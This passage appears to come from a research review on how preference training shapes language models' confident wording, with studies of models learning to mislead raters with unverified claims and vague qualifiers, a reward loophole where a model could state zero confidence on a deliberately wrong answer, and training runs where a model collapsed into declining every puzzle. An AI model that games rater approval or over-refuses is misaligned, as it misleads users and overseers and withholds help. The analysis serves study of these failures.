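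They then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with full passages, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original experiment had found no improvement. When they put the shortened passages back, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the gain. (The newer model and prompts were enough to stop accuracy from falling, even with the shortened passages.)

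Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack time to check a long document and they wanted a reward with the same weakness. That is reasonable to study, but the paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and a developer would normally let the model read the passage it was answering questions about. I would treat the reading result as evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, not as an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

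Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their model made fewer errors after training, but people may have found the remaining errors harder to spot. The researchers also did not rerun the programming task, where the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the idea that a flawed reward contributes to the problem. They trained models with correctness itself as the reward and showed evaluators the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "not sure" more often, while in the programming task evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

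### Other measurements of raters

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its errors harder to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for reaching the right answer. They then showed 75 people solutions from several stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to judge each one. People judged solutions from later stages more slowly and less accurately. The model had started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible.

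Raters' preferences didn't shape those solutions, so training on ratings isn't the only way to make a model's work hard to judge. The researchers recorded how accurately people judged the solutions but not how confident they were, so people may have been fooled more often, or they may have been guessing more often and known it. Kirchner and colleagues largely prevented the drop in accuracy by also rewarding solutions that a smaller model could check.

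A more recent experiment measured satisfaction instead of confidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with help from one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. One version was trained on ratings made straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings made after a simulated purchase had shown how well the advice worked out. A language model stood in for human raters during training. The shoppers rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

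| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, shoppers rated the two chatbots about equally, although one gave much worse advice. Those early ratings had no significant correlation with how useful the purchase was for the version trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), but they did for the other version (p = 0.0005). This is consistent with training on immediate ratings having made satisfaction a poor guide to quality. However, the shoppers never used the model as it was before either kind of training, so the experiment can't show that training removed an earlier correlation. The bad advice also included false claims, such as that a television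 had 8K resolution, and these would probably have misled people in any tone.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF in a similar shopping setting. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Unverified claims became much more common, and so did weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid commitment. Training on ratings can therefore increase vague language as well as firm claims. A phrase such as "many users find" might please a rater without indicating how likely the advice is to be right.

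### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the effect of the change in wording from that of the change in content, so they don't show how much the wording matters. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked more errors in assertive text, which makes an effect of wording plausible, but they got the assertive tone by instructing the model, not by training it.

They could start with one model before and after preference training and collect its answers to the same questions. They would count how often each version uses confident wording on its right and wrong answers, then edit only the markers, so that each set of answers exists in two forms. One form would follow the rates from before training and the other the rates from after it. Crossing two sets of content with two patterns of wording gives four conditions:

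| | Wording as before training | Wording as after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from before training | Starting point | Effect of wording alone |
| Answers from after training | Effect of content alone | Both effects together |

Raters would first judge some answers with the earlier pattern and learn which were right, so that they knew how well the wording predicted correctness. They would then judge new answers from one of the four conditions without feedback, giving a probability that each was correct. Their pay should reward honest probabilities, as $1-(p-o)^2$ does, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

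If the argument about cues is correct, the later wording should make raters more confident in wrong answers and lower their AUC even when the content stays the same. If only the content matters, changing the wording should make little difference, and developers who want raters to catch errors should worry more about invented evidence than missing hedges.

### Can raters relearn their cues?

Raters might be able to adjust. People in the Marvin and betting games became more cautious after seeing confident mistakes, and a rater who learns the right answer after each judgment could do the same. In the example, such a rater would eventually give confident answers a 61% chance of being right and the others 43%.

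This would restore calibration but not discrimination between right and wrong answers. The wording's AUC would still be 0.525, so the rater would have to check the content or find a better cue to identify the errors.

A rater would also take a while to learn this from experience. They would need to check about 50 confident answers before a fall from 75% to 61% reached two standard errors, the usual threshold for a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

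Feedback is easiest to provide when someone already has the answers, as with mathematics problems, code with thorough tests, or questions about a document an expert has read closely. But developers can often use those answers as the reward and don't need raters to judge correctness. Raters matter most for open-ended advice, long research summaries and other work with no answer key, where feedback comes late or never.

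Developers can partly get around this by having experts carefully check a small sample and showing raters the results. That would help most if the errors in the sample resembled those in the rest of the work. Developers could also wait until outcomes are known. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, shoppers lowered their ratings of the worse chatbot by about a point once they knew whether the product suited them. The experiment didn't test whether they would then have judged the next piece of advice better.

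It is hard to tell from published work how much feedback commercial raters get. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methods sections did not report how often raters agreed. Agreement is a weaker check than accuracy, since raters can all believe the same confidently worded error.

Even good feedback may not work for long if the developer keeps training on the new ratings. Once raters learn to distrust confident wording, a new reward model will give higher scores to whatever they trust instead, perhaps quotations and figures. Training will then make those more common in wrong answers too, unless raters check that the quotations are real.

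## Can models be trained to word confidence in a way that guides people well?

A model's wording can guide people well only if the model's confidence tracks correctness, its words convey that confidence, and readers act on the words sensibly. Training can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a model can learn to express its confidence accurately even though that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. Readers can also ignore a hedge that is warranted.

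Current models often fail to convey their confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 models and found that the two were only weakly associated from one question to the next. Instruction-tuned models had larger gaps between them, and changing the prompt mostly changed the spread of the stated values.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a fine-tuning method by Eikema and colleagues, addresses this problem and, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), improves the calibration of models' hedges. Like the matching rule of Steyvers and colleagues, it changes only the wording and takes the model's internal confidence as given. Liu and Cohan describe a score for such methods that gives equal weight to ten levels of internal confidence, so a model can't score well just by being sure of everything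 and always sounding sure. None of this makes the internal confidence more accurate. Improving that requires a reward that depends on whether the answers are right.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. A squared-error penalty charges $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. The average penalty is

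$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the average penalty is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.36 for stating either 0.95 or 0.25. The penalty is therefore the same for understating the chance as for overstating it by the same amount.

A model trained on this penalty alone could cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

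$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$, so an honest model gets $p^2$ and does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The 0.6 answer gets 0.36, and the deliberately wrong one gets 0. Some other penalties that encourage honest confidence can favor a wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 0.6 answer would get about −0.07, which is less than the deliberately wrong answer would get.

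Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information to answer with confidence. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUC |
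|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The drop in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison model was very poor at stating confidence. It probably stated nearly 100% for almost every answer, since its calibration error equals its error rate on both groups of questions and its AUC is 0.50. The separate confidence model is a stronger comparison. It came close to the new reward on HotpotQA but did worse on the other sets, where the new reward's calibration error was still 0.21. On mathematics problems, the two methods had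 the same calibration error (0.10), and the separate model was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The new reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its own uncertainty did. Adding that analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered its HotpotQA calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the model trained with the new reward raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09.

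These experiments test whether the model's confidence tracks its correctness. The model states its confidence as a number in a separate field, so the experiments don't test how it words confidence in prose or how readers react. The method also requires questions with known correct answers, whereas Leng and colleagues' changes to the reward use a reward model's scores.

### A reward for "I don't know"

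Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Asking it to decline doesn't seem to be enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and kept giving wrong answers.

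Their training method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a positive expected reward when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above 50% when λ is 1, or above 99% when λ is 100. When λ is 0, wrong guesses carry no penalty, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

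Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties on MATH, a set of competition problems. The shares in this table are partly calculated from the rates they report.

| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% | about 0% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 6% | 6.3% | 93% |
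| 10 | 91% | 63% | 34% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and only about one right answer per 100 questions. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed about seven right answers for each further wrong one. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not for help with homework.

A smaller model learned the same behaviour on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ at 1, its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%, and it declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones.

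With λ at 20, the puzzle model declined every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because a model can score better than that under such a high penalty. The model trained with λ at 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that always declines earns nothing. The collapse probably happens because a model makes many mistakes early in training and learns to decline before it learns to solve the puzzles. The run with λ at 10 almost collapsed too, declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 before it recovered.

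"I don't know" is hard to misread, which largely solves the problem of conveying confidence. But readers lose the model's best guess, which may be useful to someone who can check it, and they can't choose how cautious the model should be. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model to follow a penalty stated in the prompt, but the share of problems it declined varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained versions.

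The remaining answers have no hedge, so readers will probably treat them as near certain. That would be roughly correct for the most cautious MATH version, which was right 95.8% of the time when it answered. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so how people would use them is still a guess.

### Training on a listener's reactions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, built the listener into the training. They used one language model as the speaker and another as a listener, and made preference pairs as follows:

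1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The prompt asks it to express its confidence.
2. A program extracts the answer from each response and checks it against the answer key.
3. The program removes the answer from the response, so that the listener has to judge the wording instead of using its own knowledge.
4. The listener gives a probability of accepting the response. A probability above the median, 0.66, counts as acceptance.
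5. The researchers compare responses to the same question. The best outcomes, ranked equally, are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects. A rejected right answer comes next, and an accepted wrong answer is the worst.
6. The speaker trains on about 14,000 of these pairs using DPO.

Ordinary preference training rewards convincing responses, but this ranking rewards them only if the answer is also right. In one example, the untrained model confidently named the wrong Michelle Pfeiffer film. The trained model also named a wrong film but added "But I'm not too sure."

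Training with the simulated listener raised Mistral-7B's AUC from 0.54 to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58, so most of the improvement came from the listener's reactions.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked five people to accept or reject answers the model gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The researchers left out questions whose answers the person already knew.

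| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% after it, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. This tests all three requirements together, with real people and the model's own wording, but the test is small and doesn't show which requirement improved.

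Part of the improvement may have come from the model not answering. In the automated test, the trained model gave no usable answer to 25% of questions, compared with 0.8% before training. If the rate was similar for the questions in the test with people, about 20 of the 78 responses contained no answer to accept. The number of correctly rejected responses rose by only 14, from 10 to 24, so refusals alone could account for the increase. In that case, training would still have made the model more useful, but by teaching it to decline to answer rather than to hedge well.

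Training also made the model's correct answers more detailed and gave some of them an authoritative or even rude tone. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people might find this tone off-putting. On unfamiliar subjects, the model may also use it for wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that automated judges rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, but the judges didn't measure whether the model's tone still matched its accuracy.

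### Confidence in long answers

A paragraph can contain several claims, each with a different chance of being right, so *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges a text by the predictions readers make from it. Under the paper's definition, a model is well calibrated if someone who has read its paragraph can then give accurate probabilities for the possible answers to a question on the topic.

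"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and Claude 2 combined them into one that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The model then learned to write such summaries itself. In the second step, a simulated reader read each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to the answers it suggested. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, so a paragraph earned −0.51 if the reader gave that answer 60% and −2.30 if the reader gave it 10%.

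Human readers then judged paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After the first step | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

More than four fifths of the improvement came from the first step, before the simulated reader was used. The second step improved calibration and accuracy a little further.

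The human test also made reading easier than usual. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore their own knowledge and take each paragraph literally. The accuracy-only model didn't express confidence, so readers gave its answers a probability of about 100%. Their calibration error was therefore the model's error rate. Many of the other paragraphs gave percentages, which readers only had to copy. The researchers chose 15 readers from 117 candidates because they interpreted test examples as expected, and later removed five whose judgments differed too much from Claude's. The result is good evidence that the model's words conveyed well-calibrated confidence, but weak evidence about how ordinary people would act on them.

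Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material. Measured with a simulated reader, the fully trained model's calibration error was 0.108 on trivia, 0.213 on science questions and 0.342 on biomedical questions. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who relied on the hedge would have chosen between two wrong answers.

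### What people do with well-placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more recent test of how people respond to perfectly placed hedges. The researchers did not train a model to hedge, but added hedges themselves to exactly the turns where the AI system was wrong. People's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly.

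People noticed the hedges but only partly acted on them. Their ratings of how confident the system sounded fell by 50 points, while their estimates of its correctness fell by only 17. They still accepted a third of the errors, even though every hedge marked a mistake. Better training of the model can't fix this tendency to accept errors despite the hedges.

The researchers also placed hedges based on the system's own uncertainty, and 69% of these hedges marked errors. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of hedged correct turns also fell, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the imperfect hedges may have had no effect. The contrast with the perfectly placed hedges suggests that the accuracy of a model's confidence limits how much its wording can help.

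### Limits of the training methods

Training with simulated readers is cheap, but their estimates of confidence may differ from people's. In Band and colleagues' experiment, estimates of the confidence in a paragraph had a correlation of 0.89 between two people and 0.63 between people and Claude. The simulated reader used in training had learned from Claude's judgments. A model trained against such a reader for long enough could learn phrases that convey confidence to the simulated reader but not to people.

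A model might also learn to hedge everything. Saying "60%" about every answer, for example, is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are right. The squared-error penalty discourages this. If half of the answers have a 90% chance of being right and the others 30%, the average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% every time and 0.15 for stating the true chances. LACIE's ranking also penalises hedged right answers, but it penalises convincing wrong ones more, so it favours caution. Its simulated listener accepted 55% of the trained Mistral model's right answers, down from 76%, although the people in the small test showed no such drop.

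Wording that works in one language may fail in another. LACIE and the work by Band and colleagues both used English trivia for training. The bilingual participants in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* relied more on Japanese markers than on English ones, and less on German strengtheners. A model that learned from English listeners when to write "I think" could make Japanese readers too trusting if it translated the phrase directly. GPT-4o's wording also varied by language, with strengtheners making up 80% of its markers in Mandarin, almost twice their share in English.

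Training with listeners in each language would help, and choosing phrases that readers agree about might too. A reward could include how much readers' interpretations vary, which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* models with a beta distribution (a curve over probabilities that is narrower when readers agree more). Percentages are less vague, but they don't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw one percentage for the model's whole answer became less confident in their own answers but no more accurate.

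Later preference training could also undo the improvement. If raters are biased against uncertainty, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, training on their ratings would reward a model for dropping the hedges it had learned to use. Suppose that after calibration training a model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. With the small rater preference from the earlier illustration and a penalty β of 0.1, preference training would reduce these rates to about 20% and 3%, and the wording's AUC would fall from 0.725 to 0.585.

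This is a calculated result, not an observed one, and it assumes that the reward model penalizes hedges equally on right and wrong answers. LACIE gives some evidence about the opposite order, in which calibration training comes later. Its training raised the simulated listener's AUC from 0.63 to 0.79 for the chat version of Mistral-7B, which was already instruction-tuned. Developers could therefore do calibration training last, or keep rewarding accurate confidence while they train on raters' preferences.
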